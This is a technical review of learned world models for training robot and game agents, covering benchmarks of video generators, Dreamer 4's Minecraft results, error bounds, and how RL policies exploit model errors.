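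Coded simulators are much cheaper to run. If one graphics chip runs 4,000 copies of a simple robot and each advances 25 steps a second, the chip produces 100,000 steps a second. It finishes the 100 million steps in about 17 minutes, for less than a dollar, which is more than 6,000 times as fast as the learned world. The gap narrows if the agent has to learn from camera images, because the simulator must then also draw every frame.

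A coded simulator costs money to build as well as to run. Two weeks of an engineer's time to model one kitchen could cost more than the 77 chip-days. In a learned world, 100 million steps need the same amount of computation whether the agent takes them all in one kitchen or spreads them over 10,000. With a coded simulator, the labour grows with the number of kitchens, unless a program can produce the variations. A learned world therefore makes most sense for an agent that needs many different places and a moderate amount of practice in each.

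## Whether better-looking video makes a better model for agents

Advocates of video generation expect a model that produces more realistic frames to serve an agent better too. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) interprets recent evidence differently, calling visual plausibility "only a weak proxy for control utility". Researchers test the relationship by giving the same agent several models and comparing each model's image-quality scores with the agent's success.

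*A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) made an early comparison of this kind, using small models and a simulated robot arm. A planner tried many movements inside a video model, ten frames ahead, and chose those whose predicted result best matched a picture of the goal. The researchers trained several versions of the same network, one only to match pixels and others also to do well on LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look to a person.

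On a task that involved opening a sliding door, a little LPIPS training improved one network's FVD from 22.5 to 4.9, but the robot's success rate fell from 58% to 10%. Tian and colleagues show a crisp prediction in which the door moves on its own. If the door is predicted to open whatever the arm does, the planner has no basis for choosing one movement over another. When the robot had to push a block off a table, a second network's FVD improved from 20.5 to 7.3 and success rose from 50% to 83%. A developer could find out whether a better FVD meant better control only by running the robot.

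Yu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning researchers had seen something similar before. A model's accuracy at predicting the next step often had no relation to how well an agent could plan with it.

### Planning with modern video generators

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, put the question to much larger generators. They built one planning loop that works with almost any video model:

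1. A proposal policy looks at the current camera image and suggests several plans. In most tests this policy is a general vision-language model with 72 billion parameters.
2. A converter turns each plan into something the video model accepts, which may be a sentence, a camera path or a list of movements.
3. The video model generates what the agent would see under each plan.
4. A revision policy scores the generated futures and picks the best plan.
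5. The agent acts on it, takes a new picture and starts again.

They tried the loop on four kinds of task, all in simulators. In active recognition, the agent has to name an object that is half hidden or seen from a bad angle, and it may walk around first (551 attempts in 29 scenes). In image-goal navigation, it has to find the spot shown in a given photograph (144 attempts in 87 scenes). In question answering, it explores a home to answer an open-ended question (184 questions in 54 scenes). In manipulation, it controls a robot arm on four tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

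Zhang and colleagues tested several generators as released and after post-training on recordings that pair actions with the resulting camera footage. The recordings for the three household tasks came from scenes not used in the tests. The table shows a small generator, Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), with 1.5 billion parameters, and a large one, Wan2.1, with 14 billion.

| Task | No world model | SVD as released | SVD post-trained | Wan2.1 as released | Wan2.1 post-trained |
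|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active recognition | 50.3% | 57.7% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 62.6% |
| Image-goal navigation | 35.4% | 40.3% | 43.1% | 38.2% | 45.1% |
| Question answering (score) | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Manipulation | 44.5% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 44.0% | Not reported |

After post-training, the small model scored within two or three points of a model nine times its size. The gap was 9 attempts out of 551 in recognition and 3 out of 144 in navigation, so both differences could be due to chance. The small model gained much more from extra planning. Its recognition rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when the agent generated an average of 11 futures per attempt instead of 3. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget might therefore do better by generating many futures that each take little computation than a few that look better.

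More action data also helped, though slowly. Wan2.1's recognition rate rose from 60.3% to 63.3% as the post-training set grew from 400 examples to 80,000. A newer generator, Wan2.2, was trained on far more web video but performed about the same as Wan2.1 after both were post-trained on 40,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data is more worthwhile than using a better generator, and that control matters more than visual quality.

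Zhang and colleagues' best result on recognition does not fit that conclusion well. Runway Gen4, a polished commercial generator, reached 64.8% with only text prompts to steer it and no post-training. It also cut the average number of steps from 6.2 to 4.1. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for it on the other tasks, and Runway has not published the model's size. It may follow prompts better than the open models. But in active recognition the generated frames also serve as evidence about what the object is, and a half-hidden chair is easier to identify in a clear picture than in a blurry one.

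The way Zhang and colleagues measure control further complicates the conclusion. They calculate it as 1 − LPIPS between the predicted view and the true one, so a model's score depends on drawing the scene sharply and in the right colours as well as on turning the camera as instructed. Their measure of visual quality averages two programs' predictions of how much people would like an image, without comparing it to the true view. The study therefore compared accurate pictures with attractive ones, and found that accuracy mattered more.

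Recognition, navigation and question answering also mostly require the model to show a motionless home from another position. Only manipulation requires it to show how objects respond, and on that task the best model raised successes from 89 to 93 out of 200. With a much weaker starting policy, post-trained SVD raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%, about what the vision-language model achieved alone.

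### Rankings by looks and by use

Another test is to train robot policies on generated video. For the WorldArena benchmark, Shang and colleagues scored 14 models on 16 measures of video and tested six of them on more practical jobs, all in a simulator of two-armed robots. To test a model as a source of training data, they fine-tuned it on recordings from the simulator, generated new videos, and used a second network to infer the robots' movements from them. They then trained the policy π0.5 on 25 of these demonstrations and ran it 100 times on each of two tasks.

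| Source of demonstrations | Image clarity | Aesthetic score | Adjust a bottle | Click a bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 0.46 | 0.39 | 45% | 71% |
| Vidar | 0.41 | 0.41 | 13% | 53% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 15% | 41% |
| RoboMaster | 0.35 | 0.38 | 7% | 68% |
| TesserAct | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1% | 35% |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.23 | 0.33 | 7% | 21% |
| Recordings (the "real data") | | | 77% | 66% |
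| No further training | | | 2% | 5% |

The recordings beat every model by a wide margin on the bottle. On the bell, WoW and RoboMaster did slightly better than the recordings, but chance could produce a larger gap in 100 attempts.

Shang and colleagues stress the gap between how good a model's videos look and how useful the model is. Their average of all 16 measures has a correlation of 0.825 with people's ratings of the videos (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation) and 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the videos. When the model chose the robot's movements directly, the correlation with success was only 0.360, and no model succeeded on more than 35% of attempts at either task.

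The results in the table are more mixed. Ranking the models by image clarity, a purely visual measure, gives nearly the same order as ranking them by usefulness. Calculated from the table's figures, the correlation between clarity and the average of the two success rates is about 0.83. The correlation for the aesthetic score is zero, because TesserAct made the prettiest videos and almost the least useful ones. Six models are too few to make these results firm. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.98, and one of 0.600 is compatible with a true value below zero.

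The average score also includes measures of physics and of how well the video follows instructions, so it doesn't measure looks alone. WorldArena did not run the practical tests on the two commercial models that people rated highest, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, so its results don't show whether the most realistic video available would have trained the best policies.

Shang and colleagues also used world models to evaluate five policies of differing skill. Ctrl-World's ranking of the policies closely matched the simulator's. Cosmos-Predict 2.5's ranking matched less closely, although its frames were clearer (0.45 against 0.35). Ctrl-World had followed the robot arm's path more accurately (0.48 against 0.29), which one would expect to matter when a policy's movements decide the outcome. Both models made the policies look better than they were.

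*GigaWorld-1* has far more models to compare, because more than 100 teams entered the competition behind it. People watched policies act inside the teams' models and graded each video against what had happened on a real robot. Measures of visual fidelity predicted the grades best, with an average correlation of 0.78. That looks like strong evidence for realism, but the grades partly reward realism by design:

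- 3 points for the right outcome in a good video
- 2 points for the right outcome in a flawed video
- 1 point for the wrong outcome in a good video
- 0 points for the wrong outcome in a bad video

Two of the three points depend on the outcome and one on the picture, so some correlation was certain. The competition also showed that some measures were bad. Background consistency correlated negatively with the grades (−0.45), because a model that ignores every action and outputs a still picture has a perfectly consistent background. An AI judge's opinion of how well the robot and the objects interacted was also useless, with a correlation of −0.11 with the grades.

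Visual quality and response to actions can also improve together. *GigaWorld-1* gave a small Wan model the robot's movements as a drawing aligned with the video, and the model's accuracy in following the arm's path rose from 0.16 to 0.35. The drawing contained no direct information about how objects look, yet their consistency from frame to frame rose from 0.56 to 0.86.

Some video scores do predict usefulness. *DreamGen* (2025) graded generators on whether they followed instructions and respected physics, and found that the higher-scoring ones produced better training data for a simulated robot. Other tests try to carry out what the video shows. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) infers the movements from a generated video and checks each stage, such as the grasp and the lift, before it counts the task as done. In such a test in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*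 (2026), the commercial generators Kling and Hailuo scored 9.88% and 2.47%, although Kling and most of the other models that failed had done well on the benchmark's video scores. The network that inferred the movements had learned from real footage, so it may have misread unfamiliar-looking video, which would make the generators seem worse than they are.

### Choosing the best-looking future

All these comparisons are between models that differ in many ways at once. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, avoid this problem by using a single world action model, a 2-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy. Each run produces a set of movements and a picture of their result. At every decision, the researchers had the model produce four such pairs, scored the pictures, and had a simulated kitchen robot carry out the movements paired with the highest-scoring picture.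 If a better picture meant a better plan, the robot would succeed more often.

Choosing pictures by how they looked hardly improved the robot's success rate. Without any choice, the robot succeeded in 65.9% of attempts across 24 tasks. Choosing the picture with the best image quality gave 65.3%, the most attractive one 65.7%, and the one a physics judge rated most plausible 64.3%. The best visual rule, choosing for a stable background, gave 66.7%, and choosing by a value estimate built into the model gave 66.8%. The uncertainty ranges for both improvements include zero.

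Yuan and colleagues measured how much a perfect judge could have gained by returning to 48 moments in the simulator and trying 16 sets of movements from each. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing the best available set succeeded 79.2% of the time. All of that gain came from 6 of the 48 moments. In the other 42, all 16 sets succeeded or all 16 failed, so no score could have changed the result. In the 6 moments where the choice mattered, only about one set in six worked, and the scores often failed to identify one that did.

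The test put the scores at a disadvantage, because the model supplied only one future frame and several of the scoring rules were designed for whole videos. An AI judge of progress gave all four options the same mark in 79% of decisions. A longer preview might have separated the options better, but a picture can be clear and attractive even when the gripper is about to miss the handle.

### Following the action and getting the result right

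Researchers need recordings of real robots, including their mistakes, to score a prediction against what happens. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, recorded 335 episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, most of them about two minutes long. In most episodes, people controlled one of two kinds of robot or did the tasks with their own hands. In the other 60, a trained policy controlled one of the robots. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes fail. A model receives the first frame and the recorded movements, and must generate the rest of the video.

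Duan and colleagues measure the result in four ways:

- **Physical state.** At the end of each attempt, an AI judge checks statements drawn from the real recording, such as whether the gripper is holding the green cup.
- **Spatial alignment.** A program finds the arm and the objects in the generated frames and measures how far they are from their real positions.
- **Fidelity where it counts.** The program compares generated and real images only in the areas around the arm and the objects.
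- **Agreement between cameras.** For models that generate several views, the arm has to be in the right place in all of them.

The third measure fixes a fault in ordinary picture scores, which mostly reflect the background. When Duan and colleagues blurred the background heavily, the third measure stayed at 100. When they applied the same blur to the arm and fruit, it fell to 43.7. In a check with 119 people, the four measures agreed with human choices in 88% to 93% of comparisons.

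These are the scores out of 100 for five models on the main robot, for the first 30 seconds and for whole episodes.

| Model | Alignment, 30 s | Physical state, 30 s | Alignment, whole | Physical state, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 81 | 73 | 73 | 60 |
| Cosmos 3 | 67 | 53 | 25 | 33 |
| Ctrl-World | 57 | 51 | 29 | 38 |
| IRASim | 54 | 56 | 38 | 42 |
| DreamDojo | 54 | 53 | 18 | 38 |

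About 40% of attempts fail, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would be right about 60% of the time. Four of the five models score below that even in the first 30 seconds. Over whole episodes, small errors add up and their scores fall much further.

The alignment scores hide a large difference between the arm and everything else. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap on every robot. In one generated clip, the arm closes a set of drawers almost exactly as in the recording, but a green drawer stays open. When a policy controlled the robot, GE-Sim 2.0 scored much higher than IRASim on alignment (78.7 against 51.6) but no better on the physical result (57.0 against 62.2, with wide margins of error). A model can therefore follow the action correctly and still show the wrong result.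 An agent that practised in such a world would see its arm move as intended but learn the wrong effect of that movement on the drawer.

GE-Sim 2.0 receives movements as drawings aligned with the image, which may explain its lead. But its developers had also trained it on a similar, older robot from AgiBot, the company whose researchers headed the benchmark project. On a different make of robot, its overall lead shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Duan and colleagues replay fixed movements, so no agent reacts to what the model shows. Their benchmark measures interaction fidelity directly, but it does not test how much fidelity an agent needs. WorldArena 2.0, a successor to Shang and colleagues' benchmark, adds tests of policies that learn inside the models.

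### What more footage teaches

If models mostly fail on objects, more video might fix it. Dong and colleagues tested this with 30,000 hours of first-person footage, in which some 14,000 people fold clothes, shape dough, repair shoes and do about 32,000 other tasks. They trained versions of Cosmos 3 on 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 hours, then evaluated them on 150 clips from different people, places and cameras. Each model was given one frame and the person's recorded movements, and predicted the next 1.6 seconds.

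The measure was how closely the hands and handled objects in the generated video overlap those in the real one. A program outlines them in both videos, then divides the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover together. If a cup is 30 pixels wide and the model draws it 10 pixels too far to the left, the outlines share a strip 20 pixels wide out of a total of 40, so the overlap is 0.5. Because the outlining program makes mistakes, even a perfect video would score only about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

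Both scores rose with more footage. For a model with 16 billion parameters, the overlap for hands rose by 0.12 between 300 and 3,000 hours and by 0.06 between 3,000 and 30,000. To estimate where it would stop, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve that other researchers use for language models:

S(D) = S∞ − c·D^(−α)

Here D is the number of hours, S∞ is the level the curve approaches, and c and α set how fast it gets there. The limit was 0.811 for hands, but the scores for objects were still rising too steadily to show a limit.

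Dong and colleagues then changed how the model received the movements. The first version got the positions of the joints in space as a list of numbers, and the second also got a drawing of the skeleton as the camera would see it. With the drawing, training on 300 hours of footage produced hands as accurate as training on about 15,000 hours without it. The limit barely changed, at 0.800.

The saving makes sense, because the position of a hand in the picture follows from the input by geometry. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres away appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre, where f depends on the lens. If f is 500, a fingertip 10 centimetres to the side appears 100 pixels from the centre when it is half a metre away, and 125 pixels from the centre when it is 40 centimetres away. A network given only the joint positions has to learn this rule from examples, though a program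 can apply it exactly.

No such rule gives the position of the cup the hand is pushing, because the first frame doesn't reliably show how heavy or slippery the cup is. The hand also covers the point of contact, the most important part of the scene. A drawing of the hand can't supply any of this information. The drawing did help with objects at first, but with it the object score rose only 0.09, to 0.527, as the footage increased a hundredfold, and the estimated limit is 0.565. A score of 0.565 is roughly equivalent to drawing the cup 8 pixels out of place, and the hands' limit of 0.800 to an error of 3 pixels.

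Making the model four times larger raised the limit for objects by 0.034. At that rate, it would take about six more quadruplings, or about 4,000 times as many parameters, for objects to catch up with hands. The curve rests on only five amounts of footage, so extending it that far is uncertain. Models trained on more footage also got more training steps, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Dong and colleagues think this makes their limits too high, if anything.

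One change did help. During training, the researchers added extra noise to the parts of the video where things were moving near the hands, so that the network could not fill them in by copying their surroundings. At 10,000 hours, this and a heavier penalty for errors in the same areas raised the object score from 0.513 to 0.532. Extra noise in random places did almost nothing. The LPIPS score stayed at 0.235 throughout, so a developer looking only at picture quality would have seen no reason to keep the change.

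The improvement carried over to a simulated humanoid robot. Dong and colleagues replayed the decisive moments of a policy's attempts in three versions of the model, and checked how often the result, success or failure, matched the simulator's. It matched 67% of the time with the standard Cosmos 3, 71% after training on the 30,000 hours of footage, and 81% after training on the footage with the skeleton drawings and the extra noise. Over the course of these clips, each less than two seconds long, the overlap for hands fell from 0.89 to 0.85 and the overlap for objects from 0.82 to 0.71.

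## Whether agents learn from practice inside a learned world

World models still make many mistakes about objects, and an agent that practises inside one bases thousands of decisions on the model's predictions. Even so, agents have become better at Minecraft, a team battle game and controlling simulated robots by practising in learned worlds. In each case, the researchers either kept the agent close to recorded play or checked it in the actual environment.

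### Doom and diamonds

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge monsters' fireballs in a version of Doom. The agent trained entirely inside a learned model of the game, which they called a dream. It found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, but the trick did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the dream noisier so that the agent could no longer rely on the model's errors, as Kieto recounts in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026).

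The agent Dreamer 3 combined practice in a model with play in the real game. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested it on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The hardest was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game of digging and building in an endless world of blocks. The player has to collect wood, make tools, find stone and iron, smelt the iron and make an iron pickaxe before digging for the diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes.

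Dreamer 3 plays the real game throughout its training and stores what happens. Its world model compresses each observation into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list. Starting from stored moments, the agent imagines 16 steps ahead, and a second network estimates the reward after that. The policy learns only from these imagined steps. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps of real play, or about 1,400 hours. Each trained for nine days on one graphics chip, without human data. Strong rival methods got no further than the iron pickaxe. Hafner told Scientific American that the team had not designed the algorithm with diamonds in mind.

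Later agents need less real play. *Embodied Graph* (2026) compared several agents, each limited to 5 million steps. Its own agent found diamonds, and Dreamer 3 did not.

### How Dreamer 4 learns

Even 5 million trials would be far too many for most robots. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without any real trials. It learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft that OpenAI had paid contractors to play, recorded as video with every mouse and keyboard action. The agent did not play the game itself until the final test.

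At 20 steps a second, the recordings Dreamer 4 learned from contain about 183 million steps, more than Dreamer 3 played, and they show people who already knew the game. Dreamer 4 does avoid having a half-trained agent act in the real environment.

Its networks have 2 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. Training works like this:

1. A tokenizer learns to compress each frame from about 691,000 colour values to 8,192 numbers, arranged as 256 tokens. It learns by rebuilding frames after the researchers hide up to 90% of the picture.
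2. A dynamics model learns to predict the tokens of the next frame from the actions and frames of the past 9.6 seconds. It uses a version of diffusion forcing and needs only four cleaning steps per frame, so it runs at 21 frames a second on one Nvidia H100.
3. The researchers add two small output networks, called heads, which read the dynamics model's internal state. Given a task such as "mine iron ore", the policy head learns to predict what the human player did next, and the reward head learns to predict whether the player has completed the task.
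4. The agent practises. Starting from a moment in the recordings, the policy head picks an action, the dynamics model generates the next frame's tokens, the reward head scores the result, and the cycle repeats. A value head estimates the reward that would come after the rollout ends.
5. An algorithm adjusts the policy and value heads and leaves the rest of the network alone.

Hafner and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 imagination training. For each imagined moment, the algorithm compares the reward that followed with the reward that the value head expected. If the result was at least as good as expected, the chosen action becomes more likely, and otherwise it becomes less likely. The policy head minimises this loss:

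½ × average of ln π(action) over the disappointing moments
− ½ × average of ln π(action) over the other moments
+ 0.3 × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before practice, when it only imitated people. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. Suppose there are two possible actions and people chose one of them 1% of the time. If the policy raises that to 2%, the KL term is 0.004, and if it raises it to 50%, the term is 1.6, about 400 times as large. The agent can therefore refine what people did but is penalized heavily for doing something they almost never did.

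The dynamics model could also mislead the agent by predicting success too often. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on a random sample of the recordings and trained the policy head on the stretches in which players completed a task. They also hid the task from the dynamics model, which might otherwise have learned to predict iron more often when the task was to find it.

### How often Dreamer 4 succeeds

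Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 real games of 60 minutes, starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The table shows how often the agents obtained each item. The first three agents only imitate people. The first starts from an untrained network, the second from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and the third from Dreamer 4's own world model. The last column shows the third agent with imagination training added.

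| Item | Imitation, untrained network | Imitation, Gemma 3 | Imitation, world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 95.7% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Stick | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 83.9% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
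| Iron ore | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 16.2% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 7 games out of 1,000. It made an iron pickaxe in 290 games, and about one in 40 of those led to a diamond. The seven successful games took 20.7 minutes on average, about as long as an experienced person needs. If practice had made no difference, there would have been less than a 1% chance that all seven diamonds went to Dreamer 4 and none to the agent in the third column. Practice therefore almost certainly helped, but Dreamer 4 has not mastered the task.

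Practice helped greatly with the hard items but made almost no difference to the easy ones. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. Dreamer 4's seemingly much worse record can't be compared directly with Dreamer 3's, because the two were tested differently. Hafner and colleagues counted how many Dreamer 3 agents ever found a diamond, not how many games ended with one. Dreamer 3 also had easier controls, including single commands for crafting, while Dreamer 4 had to move a mouse through the game's menus.

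The starting network mattered at least as much as practice. With imitation alone, the agent that started from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games, compared with 11.2% for the agent that started from Gemma 3 and 0.6% for the one that started from an untrained network. This supports the claim, common among advocates of video generation, that learning to predict video teaches a network things that help it act. The comparison with Gemma 3 is not quite fair, however, because the world model had learned from all the Minecraft recordings, while the Gemma agent saw only the stretches in which players completed a task.

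The agent was also helped by a list of 25 instructions, written by people, that set its next task throughout the test, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. A version of the imitating agent that received no tasks made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games instead of 16.9%. Dreamer 4 learned to carry out the steps of a long plan but did not have to discover the plan.

People could also play inside the dynamics model, where they completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so an agent can't learn there to walk back to a furnace it left a minute ago. Items in the inventory also sometimes change over time.

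The dynamics model needed few recordings with actions. When Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but included actions for only 100 hours, PSNR improved by 85% as much as it did with all the actions. With 10 hours, the figure was 53%. PSNR is a poor measure of how well a model predicts small objects, so a robot model might need more recordings with actions.

Others have since worked on separate parts of the method. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Horizon Imagination, which generates several future frames in parallel to make longer rollouts practical. In *Pre-Trained Video Generative Models as World Simulators*, He, Zhang and colleagues start from existing video generators instead of training a model from scratch. They give the moving parts of the picture more weight in training, and have the agent practise most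 on the imagined steps from which it can learn most. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, an independent reproduction of the Dreamer 4 procedure, has so far covered one small task, catching a ball in a cup.

### What a small error can cost

Dreamer 4 practised in a model with visible faults and still improved. Reinforcement learning theory provides a way to calculate how much harm such faults could do.

The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100.

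Let ε be the model's largest error in a single step, measured as total variation. This is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. If a cup falls after 3% of pushes and the model says 2%, the error is 0.01. For a fixed policy and known rewards, a result called the simulation lemma limits the gap between the policy's value in the model and in reality:

|V_model − V_real| ≤ γ × ε × R_max / (1 − γ)²

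R_max is the largest reward per step. The term 1 − γ is squared because, when the agent looks further ahead, the model can be wrong at more steps and each error can affect more future reward. With γ at 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, so the model can be wrong at about 100 steps, and each error can affect up to 100 steps' worth of reward.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula overstates the danger, because it can count the same lost probability more than once. The model and reality agree on at least a share 1 − ε of the outcomes at each step, so after t steps they still agree on at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. With R_max at 1, that leads to a lower limit:

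|V_model − V_real| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

| Error per step (ε) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |

With an error of 0.01, the simulation lemma allows a gap of 99 points on a scale that ends at 100, which is too loose to be useful. Lobel and Parr's limit is the best possible, because a known case reaches it. Suppose a robot earns a point for every step that a cup stays on a table. The cup never falls in the model, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step. The policy's value is 100 in the model and 50.3 in reality.

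These limits describe the worst case, so they can guarantee that a model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous. A model with a large ε may do no harm if its errors are unrelated to the reward. For example, a video model that places the cup correctly but draws the leaves outside the window slightly wrong can have an ε close to 1. With Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, the simulation lemma becomes useless once ε reaches 0.003. Dreamer 4's model surely exceeds that in some situations, since its inventory sometimes changes by itself.

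Calculating the limits also requires the model's largest error over all situations and actions, but a developer who tests the model on recordings measures only its average error on those recordings. That average would not reflect a badly wrong prediction about a situation or action missing from the recordings.

Most agents that practise in learned worlds also use learned rewards, but errors in the rewards matter less than errors in predicting what happens next. A reward that is wrong by 0.01 at every step changes the value by at most 1 point, while a prediction error of the same size can change it by almost 50.

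### How an agent exploits a model

The simulation lemma assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy, which makes the model's errors more harmful. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 kinds of push, each of which succeeds 60% of the time in reality. The model's estimates of these success rates have random errors, typically of 10 percentage points, that average zero. The push with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 85% of the time, so the robot picks it, but it still succeeds only 60% of the time. Training makes this kind of choice among many more options at every update. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model can fall short of the best policy in reality by up to twice their error limit for a fixed policy.

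*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies includes all the small variations on some policy, a model must either exactly match the true ranking of the whole set or reverse at least one pair, unless every policy scores the same. The result holds even among policies that are close to the best.

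Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the same paper calculates how far ahead an agent can look before the model can favor one policy by more than m points when the other is actually better by more than m points. This can't happen if the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead, 1/(1 − γ), stays below about √(m/ε). With m at 1 point and a model error ε of 0.001, the limit is about 32 steps, or 1.6 seconds of Minecraft. Making the model 100 times more accurate raises the limit only tenfold.

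Kieto shows what exploitation looks like during training. Its experiment used a game in which two teams of five heroes fight along three lanes and try to destroy each other's base. Kieto's model tracks the position, health and other properties of 206 heroes, creatures and towers, and does not generate images. Hand-written rules determine a few things, such as when new creatures appear. The policy practised only inside the model, in stretches of 1,400 steps, against a copy of the game's built-in opponent.

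In early runs, the policy improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games, then collapsed to between 0 and 8 wins within four to six updates. No measure inside the learned model predicted the collapse, and reward there had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for gathering experience in safety, and the policy also lost points whenever a hero died, so avoiding fights seemed to score better.

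The model had learned from games between other players and was accurate on those. In the final policy's own games, it predicted 1.79 times as many falling towers as really fell. Kieto made three changes:

- The policy kept playing real games, and the model kept learning from them. The predicted number of falling towers dropped to 1.16 times the real number.
- A KL penalty like Dreamer 4's kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games. That version changed only when a new one won clearly more often.
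- The policy no longer lost points when a hero died.

The final policy won 421 of 600 real games (70.2%) as radiant, one side of the map, and none as dire, the other side. The game favors radiant, and the supplied opponent also wins only from that side when it plays itself. But an untrained policy won no games as radiant, so the agent did learn to play.

Kieto then tested how much the better model contributed. The researcher took a policy that won 53% of its radiant games and trained it further in two frozen models, changing nothing else. Its win rate fell to 49.0% after training in the old, less accurate model and rose to 58.2% after training in the one that had learned from the policy's real games.

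The policy also seems to have learned only what the model could reproduce. The model reproduced falling towers fairly well, and the policy destroyed 9.95 towers a game, compared with 6.2 for the supplied opponent. The model produced only 17 stuns for every 100 in the real game, and almost never at the right moment. The policy rarely stunned an enemy before a kill and hardly ever fought as a group. Kieto treats this link as an inference that still needs an experiment, such as making the model better at stuns and deaths and checking whether the policy then fights differently. The policy already played this way before the model improved, which does not fit the simplest version of the explanation.

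The project cost $382 in computing but did not save real trials. The agent played about 46,000 real games, mostly to find out which version was best. In total it took about 200 million real steps and 500 million imagined ones.

### Ways to limit exploitation

Kieto's changes are examples of two common remedies, refreshing the model and staying near the data. A third is to keep rollouts short, as Dreamer 3 does with its 16 steps, so that errors have less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans inside a model and replans at every step, found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. It attributes this to the short planning distance and the constant replanning. With short rollouts, however, the agent has to rely on a learned estimate for everything beyond the end of the rollout. In Minecraft, 16 steps cover less than a second,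 while making an iron pickaxe takes many minutes.

The theoretical case for staying near the data comes from a second version of the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this version measures the model's error on the data instead of in the worst case, and adds a term for how far the policy is from the one that collected the data. A penalty on that distance makes the model's measured accuracy more informative, but it also limits how far the agent can improve. Dreamer 4 could make an iron pickaxe more often than an imitator because people had shown it how. The penalty would probably have kept it from finding a very different way to play.

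Updating the model removes that limit, as long as somebody can run the agent in the real environment. The survey of video models describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds a robot policy's latest attempts back into its world model. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) finds errors in the model by looking at how the policy exploits them. In its model, a box jumped into a humanoid robot's hand as soon as the hand moved into a lifting pose. The researchers ran the policy that exploited this error on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the model on the recordings. A few well-chosen failures can correct a model in the places where the policy exploits it.

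An agent can also learn where its model is likely to be wrong. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), the agent estimates how far to trust each imagined experience and leaves out the unreliable ones, which improved its results by up to 23% on three simulated control tasks. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead proposes changing how the model learns. It argues that better mathematics cannot lower Lobel and Parr's limit, so progress has to come from training models with the agent's use of them in mind.

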